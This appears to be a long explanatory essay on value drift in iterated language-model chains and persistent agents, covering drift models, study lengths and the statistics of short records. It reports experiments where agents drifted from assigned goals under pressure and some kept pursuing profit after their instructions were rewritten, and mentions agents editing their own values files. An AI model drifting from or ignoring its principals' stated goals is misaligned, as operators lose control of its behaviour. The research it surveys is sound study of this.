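# What short drift experiments can show about long AI deployments

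## Chains, steps and three patterns of drift

Value drift is an unplanned change in an AI system's values, goals or behavioural tendencies. It can happen while a system is in use, or between one generation of models and the next. Researchers study it mostly through short, repetitive experiments on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical experiment, based on the children's game of telephone. A model retold a text, a fresh copy of the model retold that version, and so on for fifty retellings.

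An agent is a language model that acts by itself through tools such as email and a web browser. An agent left running for a year might revise its own notes every night, merging some entries and replacing others, and work from the result the next day. It would do this 365 times in the year, and a busier agent would do it thousands of times. As in a chain of retellings, the output of each round goes into the next, so small changes can build up. Whether fifty retellings are any guide to the agent's values in its twelfth month depends on how the changes build up. They might accumulate without limit, level off, or stay small until a single round changes a great deal at once.

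### What a chain passes on

A chain is a sequence in which each output, memory state or trained model becomes the input to the next step. A step is one pass through the process that can change the state, and the state is whatever carries over from one step to the next. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) defines an agent's state as all the information it retains at a given moment (its task, summaries of its history, code, files). In that paper, the language model supplies the transition rule, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state.

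In a transmission chain the state is a text. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design in 1932 with human participants, each of whom passed on what the previous one had produced. For language models, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, write one step as a random draw:

s(t+1) ~ T( · | s(t))

Here s(t) is the current sentence, and the transition rule T depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. For example, the model receives "We begin with a prologue" and returns "We start with a prologue", and the next call receives only the second sentence. If the model, prompt and settings stay the same, T does too, and the chain is called uniform. Geng and colleagues also tried alternating between prompts. This changes T from step to step, but one can still treat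 the chain as uniform by counting the active prompt as part of the state. The same method works for almost anything that varies, but the more one adds to the state, the smaller the share of possible states a short chain visits.

Each step in a self-training chain is a generation, in which a model trains on text produced by the previous model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats each generation as one step of iterated learning, an older line of research in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Self-training therefore belongs to the same family as the telephone game.

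The state of a self-training chain depends on the set-up. In many of the runs in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), every cycle restarts from the same initial model, so only the generated dataset passes from one cycle to the next. In other runs, each cycle continues training the previous cycle's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the weights retain the effects of earlier cycles.

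The third kind of chain is the agent memory loop, where the state is a set of stored notes. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running persistent agents, keeps these notes as plain text files. According to *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what it saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state". A file of long-term facts and decisions loads at the start of each session, and daily notes hold the running details. By default, a job described in *Dreaming* runs at three every morning. It selects candidates from recent material, and a model decides which to add to the long-term file, which to merge with existing entries and which to use as replacements for old entries. A night when nothing qualifies and the file stays the same still counts as a step, because the process could have changed the state.

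Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar feature for developers, a scheduled review of past sessions that either updates an agent's memory automatically or holds the changes for a person to approve.

The steps that matter in a memory loop are memory writes and reflections. A memory write adds to or rewrites the stored text that the agent reads later. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the operations as adding, updating and deleting. In a reflection, the agent reviews its memories and may revise its summary of itself, its goals or its values. The idea comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation whose characters drew general conclusions whenever recent events in their memory had scored high enough for importance. The program stored each conclusion alongside the raw observations, so later reflections could start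 from earlier ones, much as each retelling of a story starts from the previous one.

An agent's notes may include its values. Each agent in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a group running at Northeastern University, has a file named SOUL.md that sets out its personality, values and communication style. The agent reads this file at the start of every session and can edit it like any other file. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent's state into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, self-description, memory, and any changes to the weights during use. In an agent that only edits notes, the self-description and memory change but the weights don't.

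### Putting a number on values

To measure drift, an experimenter has to get a number from a text file or a set of weights. The simplest way is to use a questionnaire, which records stated values and can be repeated at every step. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, object that such answers show values in isolation, and they look at conversations instead. They gave about 1,200 simulated people positions on two cultural dimensions, taken from real respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, and had them argue over topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the program wrote a summary into the simulated person's memory, including an estimate of how the discussion had affected that person's values.

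The design measures separately whether a persona expresses its assigned values at the start and whether it keeps them. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values at the start. A study that only compared late behaviour with the assigned profile would have counted all of those failures as drift.

A second measure is the choices a model makes in test dilemmas. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) uses 1,730 scenarios, each with a conflict that gets harsher over three successive tasks, and tracks how the values behind a model's choices shift across those tasks.

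A third is adherence to a given goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with an instruction such as minimising carbon emissions, then exposed them to emails and news that favoured profit. Their score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its goal drift is 0.2. They scored trades because a model's own account of its goals may be unfaithful. A follow-up with newer models, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), adds a condition more like a chain, in which an agent takes over the context of a weaker agent that has already drifted.

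These measures come reasonably close to what people mean by values. So do the trait scores of Roe and colleagues, who had a second model rate answers from 1 to 100 for tendencies such as sycophancy and misanthropy. Most chain studies, however, measure proxies, which are properties of the output that are easy to compute but only loosely related to values. Perez and colleagues tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Geng and colleagues counted distinct sentences and compared wordings. Shumailov and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's predictions diverge from those of a reference model over a conversation, and explicitly distinguished this "context drift" from a departure from intended values.

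An agent could keep writing polite notes of constant length while its priorities changed. A toxicity curve that levels off is good evidence about tone, but applying it to values assumes that repetition affects both in the same way, and the proxy studies do not test that assumption.

### Three patterns

Let x(t) be the measured quantity after t steps, such as a sycophancy score or the share of a portfolio in goal-aligned stocks. Let e be the random part of a single step, which has mean zero and standard deviation s and is independent of what came before.

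**Random-walk drift** has nothing to pull the system back:

x(t+1) = x(t) + e

After n steps the variance is n·s², so the typical distance from the start is s times the square root of n. Suppose a trait score on a 100-point scale moves by about one point per step. After 10 steps it will typically be about 3 points from where it began. Roe and colleagues count a trait as amplified when it rises at least 15 points above its starting score, and the typical displacement of this walk reaches 15 points only after 225 steps. After 10,000 steps the formula gives 100 points, the width of the whole scale, so a real score would have reached one end long before then. Because the direction is random, the average across many copies of the agent stays the same even as the copies spread out, and a study that reports only averages can miss this kind of drift.

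**Saturating convergence** adds a pull towards a stable level:

x(t+1) = m + λ(x(t) − m) + e

The level m is the attractor, a state that chains move towards from many different starting points. The persistence λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between a chain and m that remains after one step. After n steps, a share λ^n of the starting gap remains. The half-life, the number of steps it takes the gap to halve, is ln 2 / (−ln λ), which is 6.6 steps at λ = 0.9 and 69 steps at λ = 0.99.

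Random disturbances fade at the same rate. One that struck k steps ago survives at λ^k of its size and contributes s²λ^(2k) to the variance. Adding up the contributions of all n steps gives

variance = s²(1 − λ^(2n)) / (1 − λ²)

which stops growing once λ^(2n) is close to zero. Setting λ = 1 in the first equation removes the pull and returns the random walk. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, draws the same contrast in continuous time, between Brownian motion, whose spread grows with the square root of time, and a mean-reverting process, whose spread stays bounded.

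Work on AI drift already uses this equation under other names. Dongre and colleagues regress the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current level, change = a + b·D + noise. That is the convergence formula with m = −a/b and λ = 1 + b. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) has the continuous form,

dD = (α − γD)dt + σ dW

where α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ the rate at which a behavioural contract pulls it back, and σ dW the noise. Drift then settles around α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ), and over one unit of time λ equals e^(−γ). The two models carry different weight as evidence. Dongre and colleagues estimate the pull from data, so it could have come out as zero. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* the definition requires γ to be positive, and convergence follows from the assumption.

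Convergence also doesn't guarantee good values. The formula determines how fast a system approaches m, but not whether its developers would want it to end up there.

**An abrupt shift** is a large change within one or a few steps, after which the system stays in a new state. Its formula concerns timing. The hazard p is the probability that a shift happens in any one step, given that none has happened yet. If p is constant, the chance of getting through n steps without a shift is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

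1 − (1 − p)^n

and the average wait is 1/p steps. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the jump, and nothing before the jump need announce it. In a memory loop, one replaced line in a file like SOUL.md might be enough. OpenClaw's nightly job does reject any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. This caps the amount of old text that one step can lose, which is a different thing from capping the change in behaviour.

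The table applies the formulas to chains of 10 and 10,000 steps. "Spread" is the standard deviation of x, in units of the single-step s.

| Pattern | After 10 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | spread 3.2 s | spread 100 s |
| Convergence, λ = 0.9 | 35% of the starting gap left; spread 2.2 s | no gap left; spread 2.3 s |
| Convergence, λ = 0.99 | 90% of the starting gap left; spread 3.0 s | no gap left; spread 7.1 s |
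| Abrupt shift, p = 1/1,000 | 1% chance of a shift | over 99.9% chance |
| Abrupt shift, p = 1/10,000 | 0.1% chance of a shift | 63% chance |

After ten steps, the spreads of a random walk and a slow convergence differ by a few per cent, and probably neither of the two shift processes has produced a shift yet. After ten thousand steps, the random walk has spread fourteen times as far as the slow convergence, and a shift is likely or nearly certain.

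### Mixtures

Real chains need not follow one formula. Tallam argues that the main danger in self-modifying agents is that updates, each reasonable in itself, accumulate into behaviour nobody authorised. If such updates lean even slightly in one direction, the total drift grows faster than a random walk. A lean of a tenth of s per step adds up to one s after 10 steps, which is hard to distinguish from the noise, and to 1,000 s after 10,000 steps, which is ten times the spread of the noise. Dongre and colleagues argue that drift need not accumulate this way. Their evidence comes from single conversations, while Tallam is concerned with files and memories that outlast a conversation, so both could be right about their own case.

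A chain can also wander for a while and then stop changing. Shumailov and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which each generation learns exactly the frequencies in a finite sample from the previous one. The frequencies drift randomly and without bias, but an item missing from one sample can never return. Eventually only one item remains, and all later generations are identical. Geng and colleagues add the possibility of periodic behaviour, in which a chain cycles through a few states forever.

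The mixture that matters most for long deployments is convergence interrupted by shifts, in which the system settles around one attractor until a shift moves it to another. If a chain has λ = 0.9 and a one in 10,000 chance of a shift at each step, its starting point has almost no effect after fifty steps, but it stays around the same attractor for an average of 10,000 steps. A fifty-step record therefore has a 99.5% chance of containing no shift.

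## How many steps experiments run and how many deployed agents take

Most drift experiments run for five to a few hundred steps. A year of deployment can contain a handful of steps or tens of thousands, depending on what counts as a step, so the gap between experiments and deployments depends as much on that definition as on the agent.

### How long the experiments run

Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 retelling chains of 50 steps each. They used 20 human-written texts, six models and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, continue it), and ran each combination five times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 100 steps, using translation instead of retelling. In each step, a model translated an English document into a second language, such as French or Thai, and then back into English. Each round trip took two model calls,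 or 200 per chain, but it counts as one step here because the researchers compared only the English versions.

Chains of training generations are much shorter. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one. They also trained matching copies on fresh real text, to separate the effect of synthetic data from that of more training. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) took GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, through fifteen generations.

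Computing time is only part of the reason for stopping so early. Benati and colleagues needed about 42 hours on four A100 processors to train GPT-2 from scratch, but only about ten minutes for each later generation. At that rate, 5,000 generations would take about 35 days, which is slow but possible. They did run 5,000 generations of a far smaller network, which predicts the next symbol in a sequence made from ten symbols. There was less reason to continue with GPT-2, because by generation 15 the untreated model was already predicting ordinary text very badly.

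In a conversation, a step is a turn, and Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task had eight. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) used trading quarters as steps, and its longest runs had 74. The follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, had runs of up to 52 quarters, including those a weaker agent played before the tested agent took over.

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, simulated the whole lives of 25 agents on a grid where each needed water to survive. On each tick of the simulation's clock, an agent could take one action, such as moving, trading or attacking. The main runs lasted up to 300 ticks, and a second set lasted 40.

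*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, the design closest to a deployed memory loop. It generates a series of conversations, called sessions, of roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words each, and the memory system under test processes each one before the next begins. Runs last 50 to 200 sessions. For someone who talks to an assistant once a day, 200 sessions is more than six months.

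| Study | One step | Steps | Chains | What the authors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupte and colleagues | training generation | 5 | 2 synthetic, 2 real-text controls | internal representations |
| Dongre and colleagues | conversation turn | 8 | 3 models | divergence from a reference model |
| Benati and colleagues, GPT-2 | training generation | 15 | 5 per condition | perplexity |
| Perez and colleagues | retelling | 50 | 100 per model and instruction | toxicity, positivity, difficulty, length |
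| *Inherited Goal Drift* | trading quarter | up to 52 | 10 per model and setting | share of money in goal-aligned stocks |
| Arike and colleagues | trading quarter | up to 74 | 20 per model and setting | share of money in goal-aligned stocks |
| Mohamed and colleagues | translation and back | 100 | 450 per model and language | factual accuracy, similarity to the original |
| Zhu and colleagues | session processed into memory | 50 to 200 | over 400 | recall and updating of facts |
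| Ng and colleagues | tick | 40, or up to 300 | 3 and 9 runs of 25 agents | edits to stated moral boundaries |
| Benati and colleagues, toy model | training generation | 5,000 | 10 per condition | learned transition probabilities |

Several of the longest chains concern facts, wording or symbol frequencies. The longest chain that tracks goals has only 74 steps. MicroVerse ran for 300 ticks, but its agents could not revise their identities on every tick, and in the 40-tick runs they rarely revised them.

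### Goal drift over 100,000 tokens

The experiments by Arike and colleagues are long when measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Some runs exceed 100,000 tokens. The agent traded stocks for a simulated hedge fund, with the goal of either profit or low carbon emissions. Each quarter it received a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it could look up emissions, buy and sell. The fast-growing stocks were also the heavy emitters, so no portfolio could serve both goals. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

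In the first experiment, the agent worked for 30 quarters under pressure from emails and news, none of which told it to change its goal. Drift scores range from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). When the instructions only stated the goal, agents working for profit finished with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents working for low emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. In the profit condition, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed nearly all of the drift. Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing what a pension fund needed for its retirees.

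In the second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion in assets, notice that this had happened, and then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, and the second phase always lasted ten quarters. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phases it kept a few stocks that it should have sold.

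Failing to sell was the more common fault in every model. The authors scored it separately by taking the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks and subtracting the same share in an undisturbed run. They also asked each agent at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. The agents' self-reports therefore agreed well with their behaviour here, although the authors distrusted self-reports.

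The authors ran three further tests to find the cause. First, they replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell far below its earlier level, so distance from the original instructions did little by itself. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which is consistent with the agents copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant, and the authors call it suggestive.

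In the last test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued a record from the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less with Claude's record, and Claude sometimes bought the wrong stocks with GPT-4o mini's, though most of these differences were also not significant. *Inherited Goal Drift* later found that newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters under pressure, but that several still drifted when they continued the record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

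If past examples cause more drift than context length does, tokens are a poor unit for measuring drift, and 100,000 tokens cover 74 quarters of behaviour. The agent's context only grew. The original goal stayed at the top, unchanged, and no summary replaced any of the history. So the experiments used many tokens but never rewrote the agent's memory, whereas an agent that runs for months may rewrite its memory every night. Arike and colleagues judged their simulation too easy to measure drift reliably in models as strong as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and recommended longer tasks.

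### Projections from a simulation

Much larger numbers come from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a paper on teams of agents in business settings. In the simulation, drift cuts the task success rate from 87.3% to 50.6% and triples the number of times a person has to step in. These headline figures are projections, not measurements of deployed agents.

Rath modelled 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance. They ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions and represented 3 to 18 months of use. Rath measured drift against the first 20 interactions of each workflow, using a stability index that combined twelve measures, such as how consistently an agent chose its tools and how often agents agreed. In the model, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50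 between interactions 300 and 400.

This acceleration depends on the behaviour Rath assigned to the simulated agents, so it is less alarming than it would be in a real log. The paper's very small p-values show only that two groups of simulated workflows differed. The median workflow also had only 127 interactions, so the evidence for late acceleration comes from the minority of workflows that ran longer. The index could still be useful if applied to the records of a working system.

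### Counting steps in deployed agents

One such record is in *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026), which describes a program for running a persistent agent. It reports on one agent with one operator over 23 days, with the agent running on 19 of them. The agent works in cycles. Each cycle begins when the operator sends a message, an email arrives or a scheduled job starts, and it ends with a response. Another process then writes a short review of what worked and what failed, and turns it into a narrative entry and stored examples for later use.

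Over the 23 days, the agent made 494 narrative entries. It called tools 3,797 times, delegated work to sub-agents 213 times and used 10.8 million tokens. The full log has 24,035 entries, because it records every model call, tool use, safety decision and delegation.

In one 56-second cycle on 28 March, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, and two of the tool calls wrote to memory. It read 40,756 tokens and wrote 189, so token totals for deployed agents may consist mostly of rereading. The same limitation applies to simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, a test cited in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens, about twice Springdrift's total, but one can't infer from that figure how often the agent rewrote its notes.

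The Springdrift log records at least 494 memory writes, since each narrative entry is one and deliberate writes, like the two on 28 March, add to the total. It records no edits to the agent's stated values, which Springdrift keeps in a character file that the operator writes and the agent cannot change while running. The review after each cycle covers only that cycle and cannot revise the file. The same 23 days therefore contain 24,035 steps, about 500, or none, depending on what counts as a step.

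Past experience could still change how the agent acts, because stored examples and facts return in later cycles. Brady built a detector for drift in the agent's character but did not evaluate it, so the log shows how many steps the agent took but not whether its values changed. The log also had faults. On 15 March the agent noticed that some records were incomplete, and on 21 March it found that questions from sub-agents had been entering the main loop as messages from the operator.

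Springdrift halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, so at the end of the 23-day record, a fact from the first day still had about 60% of its original confidence. The record is therefore too short to show what happens once most of the early memories have faded.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Each agent had about 400 sessions, or 57 a day. When an agent's context filled up, the software compacted it by replacing the older content with a summary. Wilson and colleagues recorded these compactions because compaction might cause sudden changes in behaviour.

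They also denied every agent write access to its SOUL.md file, to prevent a kind of drift seen in other agents. Both deployments therefore prevented agents from directly editing their self-descriptions, so neither record gives a rate for such edits.

### One year, counted several ways

In *Generative Agents*, a model scored each event from 1 (mundane) to 10 (life-changing), and an agent reflected once the scores of its recent events added up to more than 150. This happened roughly two or three times a day, which would make 730 to 1,095 reflections in a year. Each time, the program asked for five insights and stored them, so a year of reflections would add at least 3,650 to 5,475 general statements to the agent's memory.

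The calculation assumes that a deployed agent meets important events as often as the characters in a simulated town did, which might not be true. The agent reflects after about 30 events if they score 5 for importance on average, and after about 75 if they average 2. An agent that mostly files invoices would therefore reflect less often than one that settles disputes, even with the same software.

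The table below uses Springdrift's rate of 26 narrative entries per operating day for memory writes. All yearly totals assume that the agent works every day at a steady rate.

| Event | Rate | Where the rate comes from | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement or retraining of the model | 4 a year | assumed: once a quarter | 4 |
| Nightly memory review | 1 a day | OpenClaw's default schedule; assumed: no night missed | 365 |
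| Compaction of context | 1.4 a day | assumed: 57 sessions a day, each adding 5,000 tokens to a 200,000-token context | about 520 |
| Reflection | 2 to 3 a day | *Generative Agents*; assumed: a deployed agent reflects as often | 730 to 1,095 |
| Memory write | 26 a day | Brady, narrative entries only; assumed: the same rate all year | about 9,500 |
| Model call | 156 a day | assumed: six for each narrative entry, as in the cycle of 28 March | about 57,000 |

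A year of deployment is seven times as long as a fifty-step chain if each nightly review counts as a step. It is 15 to 22 times as long if the steps are reflections, 190 times if they are memory writes, and more than 1,100 times if they are model calls. AgingBench's longest runs have 200 sessions, which would cover more than half a year of nightly reviews but only about a week of memory writes. An agent could also be busier than this, since Springdrift's default limit of 20 self-started cycles an hour would permit 175,200 a year.

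For random-walk drift, the choice of unit matters less than these ratios suggest, because the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. A year produces four to five times the spread of a fifty-step chain if only reflections move an agent's values, and about fourteen times if every memory write moves them equally. The choice matters more for abrupt shifts, because each extra step is another chance for one to happen.

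### Which steps can change values

The table counts all events of one type equally, but some move an agent's values more than others. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes to its calendar and ten to its self-description. Assume each calendar entry moves a value score by 0.01 points in a random direction, and each self-description edit moves it by 1 point, also in a random direction. By the square-root rule, the calendar entries together typically move the score by about 0.3 points and the edits by about 3, so ten of the 1,010 writes would cause most of the drift.

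The result depends on the small changes from routine writes being random. If those changes are all in the same direction, perhaps because the agent's owner always puts work before family, they add up to 10 points and outweigh the edits. An analyst who leaves routine writes out of the count is therefore assuming that their changes have no common direction.

There is some evidence that self-descriptions have a large effect. Wilson and colleagues gave agents on the same model different versions of SOUL.md. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261, for one designed to explain things. When agents used the default file on five different models, the average ranged only from 92 to 216. These comparisons measured length, not values, and used separate agents rather than one agent before and after an edit. But agents read the file at the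 start of each session, so a single edit could plausibly change every session after it.

Direct edits can also be very rare. In MicroVerse, an agent can revise its stated identity only during a reflection, which begins when its new memories reach a set threshold of importance. Ng and colleagues tried three thresholds in runs of 40 ticks with 25 agents, which allows at most 1,000 actions per run. The whole population made five revisions at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one, and one at the highest, which was 150, the same as in *Generative Agents*. An agent therefore had far fewer than 40 chances to change its identity in a run of 40 ticks.

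However, counting only the edits would be too simple. In one test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the experimenters rewrote its instructions to demand low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode consistently kept pursuing profit. Their own behaviour over the previous 15 quarters influenced these two models more than a complete change to the text that defined their goal.

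Ordinary facts can also affect the self-description. A reflection in *Generative Agents* starts from the 100 most recent records in memory, whatever they concern. A run of entries about cancelled meetings might lead an agent to conclude that its owner is unreliable, and later reflections could build on that conclusion. But an entry that no later step reads has no effect on behaviour. Springdrift retrieves at most four past examples at a time, so most of its stored examples have no effect in any one cycle. It tracks how often it retrieves each example, so one could count the writes that later steps used, but Brady's published totals do not include that count.

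## Telling a random walk from convergence in a short chain

Over ten steps, a converging score that starts at its attractor with a persistence of λ = 0.99 spreads almost as far as a random walk. Its typical distance from the start is 3.02 step sizes, compared with 3.16 for the random walk. The gap grows slowly, to 5.6 against 7.1 after 50 steps and 7.0 against 14.1 after 200. After 10,000 steps, the converging score has spread only a fourteenth as far as the random walk.

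A random walk and a converging chain look alike at first because the pull toward the attractor is weak when the score is close to it. At λ = 0.99, each step removes one per cent of the current deviation. When the score is three step sizes from the attractor, the pull is 0.03 step sizes, about 1/33 of the random part of the step. The pull matters only once the score is far enough away for these small corrections to add up over many steps.

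An experimenter could run many copies of the chain and compare their spread with the spread expected under each process. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, she would need about 2,000 chains of 10 steps or about 80 chains of 50 steps, even if she knew the exact step size. Few drift experiments repeat the same chain that often, and the large retelling study repeated each chain only five times. The usual alternative is to fit the convergence formula to a single record and check whether the estimate of λ is below 1.

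### Why short records give low estimates of persistence

The estimate of λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict each value from the one before it. In a short chain this slope is too low on average, so a random walk can look like convergence.

A small example shows how large the error can be. A score starts at 0, and a coin toss moves it up or down by 1 at each of three steps. This is a random walk, so the true λ is 1. Of the eight equally likely paths, the two that keep going in one direction, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, give an estimate of 1. The two that alternate, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, give −1, and the other four give 0. The eight estimates average 0, which would mean that a deviation disappears in one step.

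An experimenter can mistake a random walk for convergence because she does not know where the attractor is and has to estimate it from the same few values she is testing. The fit places the attractor near the middle of the values the chain visited. Every chain has values on both sides of its own average, so any movement from one side towards the other looks like a return to the attractor.

Kendall (1954), in *Note on Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelation*, and Marriott and Pope (1954), in *Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelations*, published early formulas for this bias. For a record of n values, the standard approximation is

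average error in the estimate of λ ≈ −(1 + 3λ)/n

If the experimenter knows the attractor, the bias is only −2λ/n, a result that appears in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009). For λ near 1, having to estimate the attractor therefore doubles the bias. The table applies the first formula to a chain with λ = 0.99 and a true half-life of 69 steps.

| Length of record | Average estimate of λ | Half-life it implies |
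|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.3 steps |
| 50 | 0.91 | 7.4 steps |
| 200 | 0.97 | 23 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.986 | 49 steps |

At fifty steps, the average estimate implies convergence about nine times faster than that of the real process. The top row is only a rough guide, because the formula is an approximation for long records. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, found that a correction linear in λ is too inaccurate for short records. The formula also doesn't cover the random walk itself, which is the case an experimenter most wants to rule out. Le Breton and Pham pointed out that the expansions by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope apply only to the stable case, in which λ lies strictly between −1 and 1.

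Sørbye and colleagues replaced the formula with simulation. For each record length from 10 to 50, they generated 10,000 series at each of 191 true values of λ and worked out which true value usually underlies a given estimate. At a length of 15, their correction turns any estimate above about 0.5 into a value close to 1. So a fifteen-step chain with an estimated λ of 0.5, which would imply a half-life of one step, could easily be close to a random walk.

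The correction removes the bias but adds no information, and it magnifies random errors. At a length of 15, it raised the typical error of the estimate from 0.26 to 0.29. With an error of 0.29, a corrected estimate of 0.70 covers a range from 0.41 to 0.99, or half-lives from less than one step to 69 steps. At a length of 30, the typical error was still 0.17.

Retelling studies avoid most of this bias when they estimate an attractor by comparing many texts with different starting values, because the experimenter, not the chain, sets those values. The bias mainly affects studies that follow one chain, or a few, from step to step.

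The usual remedy is a test that David Dickey and Wayne Fuller introduced in 1979, which allows for the bias. The experimenter divides the estimate of λ − 1 by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is more negative than a random walk would usually produce. In an ordinary regression on 100 observations, a ratio below about −1.66 would be significant at the 5% level. Gonzalo and Lee (1996), in *Relative Power of t Type Tests for Stationary and Unit Root Processes*, simulated random walks of that length and found that the threshold has to be −2.89 when the experimenter also estimates the attractor, so using the ordinary threshold would classify far too many random walks as stable.

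### Measurement noise as a false pull

The formulas so far assume that the experimenter can measure the state exactly, which she usually can't do in drift experiments. A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a second model that grades the answers may award 62 points the first time and 66 the next, even though the agent's memory hasn't changed.

If each reading contains an independent error, the reading after an unusually high one will probably be lower, because the error that raised the first reading is gone. In a regression, this fall looks like a pull towards the attractor, even if the true score is following a random walk.

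The size of the effect depends on how large the measurement error is relative to the real movement. In a random walk of n values, the variance around the chain's own average is about (n + 1)/6 times the variance of a single step, or 8.5 times for fifty values. If the measurement error is typically twice as large as a step, it adds another 4 times the step variance, and the slope shrinks to roughly 8.5/12.5 = 0.68. That slope implies a half-life of less than two steps, even though the process has no attractor. Small-sample bias lowers the estimate further.

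The Dickey-Fuller test has the same problem. Gonzalo and Lee simulated series in which successive changes partly cancel, as they do when someone measures a random walk with independent error. Restated in terms of drift experiments, their results show that a test designed to reject a true random walk 5% of the time rejected a noisily measured one 24% of the time when the measurement error was 0.8 of a step, 58% at 1.4 steps and 94% at 2.8 steps. A random walk can therefore pass a statistical test for stability, and is more likely to pass when the measure is noisier.

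Including several earlier changes in the regression partly fixes this, because they absorb the cancelling pattern. With four earlier changes, false rejections fell to about 5%, 6% and 13% at the same three noise levels. But the extra terms also weakened the test. With no measurement noise and a true λ of 0.9, it detected the convergence in 24% of series instead of 31%. This correction also needs a reasonably long record. Eight values contain seven changes, and if the regression uses four earlier changes to predict each new one, only three remain to fit six coefficients.

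Unlike drift, measurement noise does not accumulate. If s is the size of a step and r is the size of the measurement error, the variance of the measured change over k steps of a random walk is k·s² + 2r². Only the first term grows with k, so over enough steps the drift will outgrow the noise. If the error is 2.8 times the step size, the two terms are equal after about 16 steps. Economists use this idea in the variance-ratio test, which compares the variance of changes over long and short periods.

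The test needs a great deal of data. In *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, Poterba and Summers (1988) simulated a price made of a random walk and a temporary component with a half-life of 2.9 years. They generated 25,000 records, each with 720 monthly returns, which is sixty years of data or about twenty half-lives. When the temporary component produced three-quarters of the variance in monthly returns, the best variance-ratio test failed to detect it in 81% of records. The most powerful test available, which used the exact form of the process, failed in 76%. When the temporary component produced only a quarter of the variance, every test failed in more than 92% of records.

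Even detecting the part of the price that fades would not have shown that the price was bounded, because the other part was a random walk. An agent's score could likewise combine moods that fade within a few sessions with values that drift indefinitely. Rejecting a random walk also does not establish mean reversion. *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (1988) reports that weekly American share returns from 1962 to 1985 strongly contradicted the random walk but did not support a mean-reverting model either.

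### Span and the number of measurements

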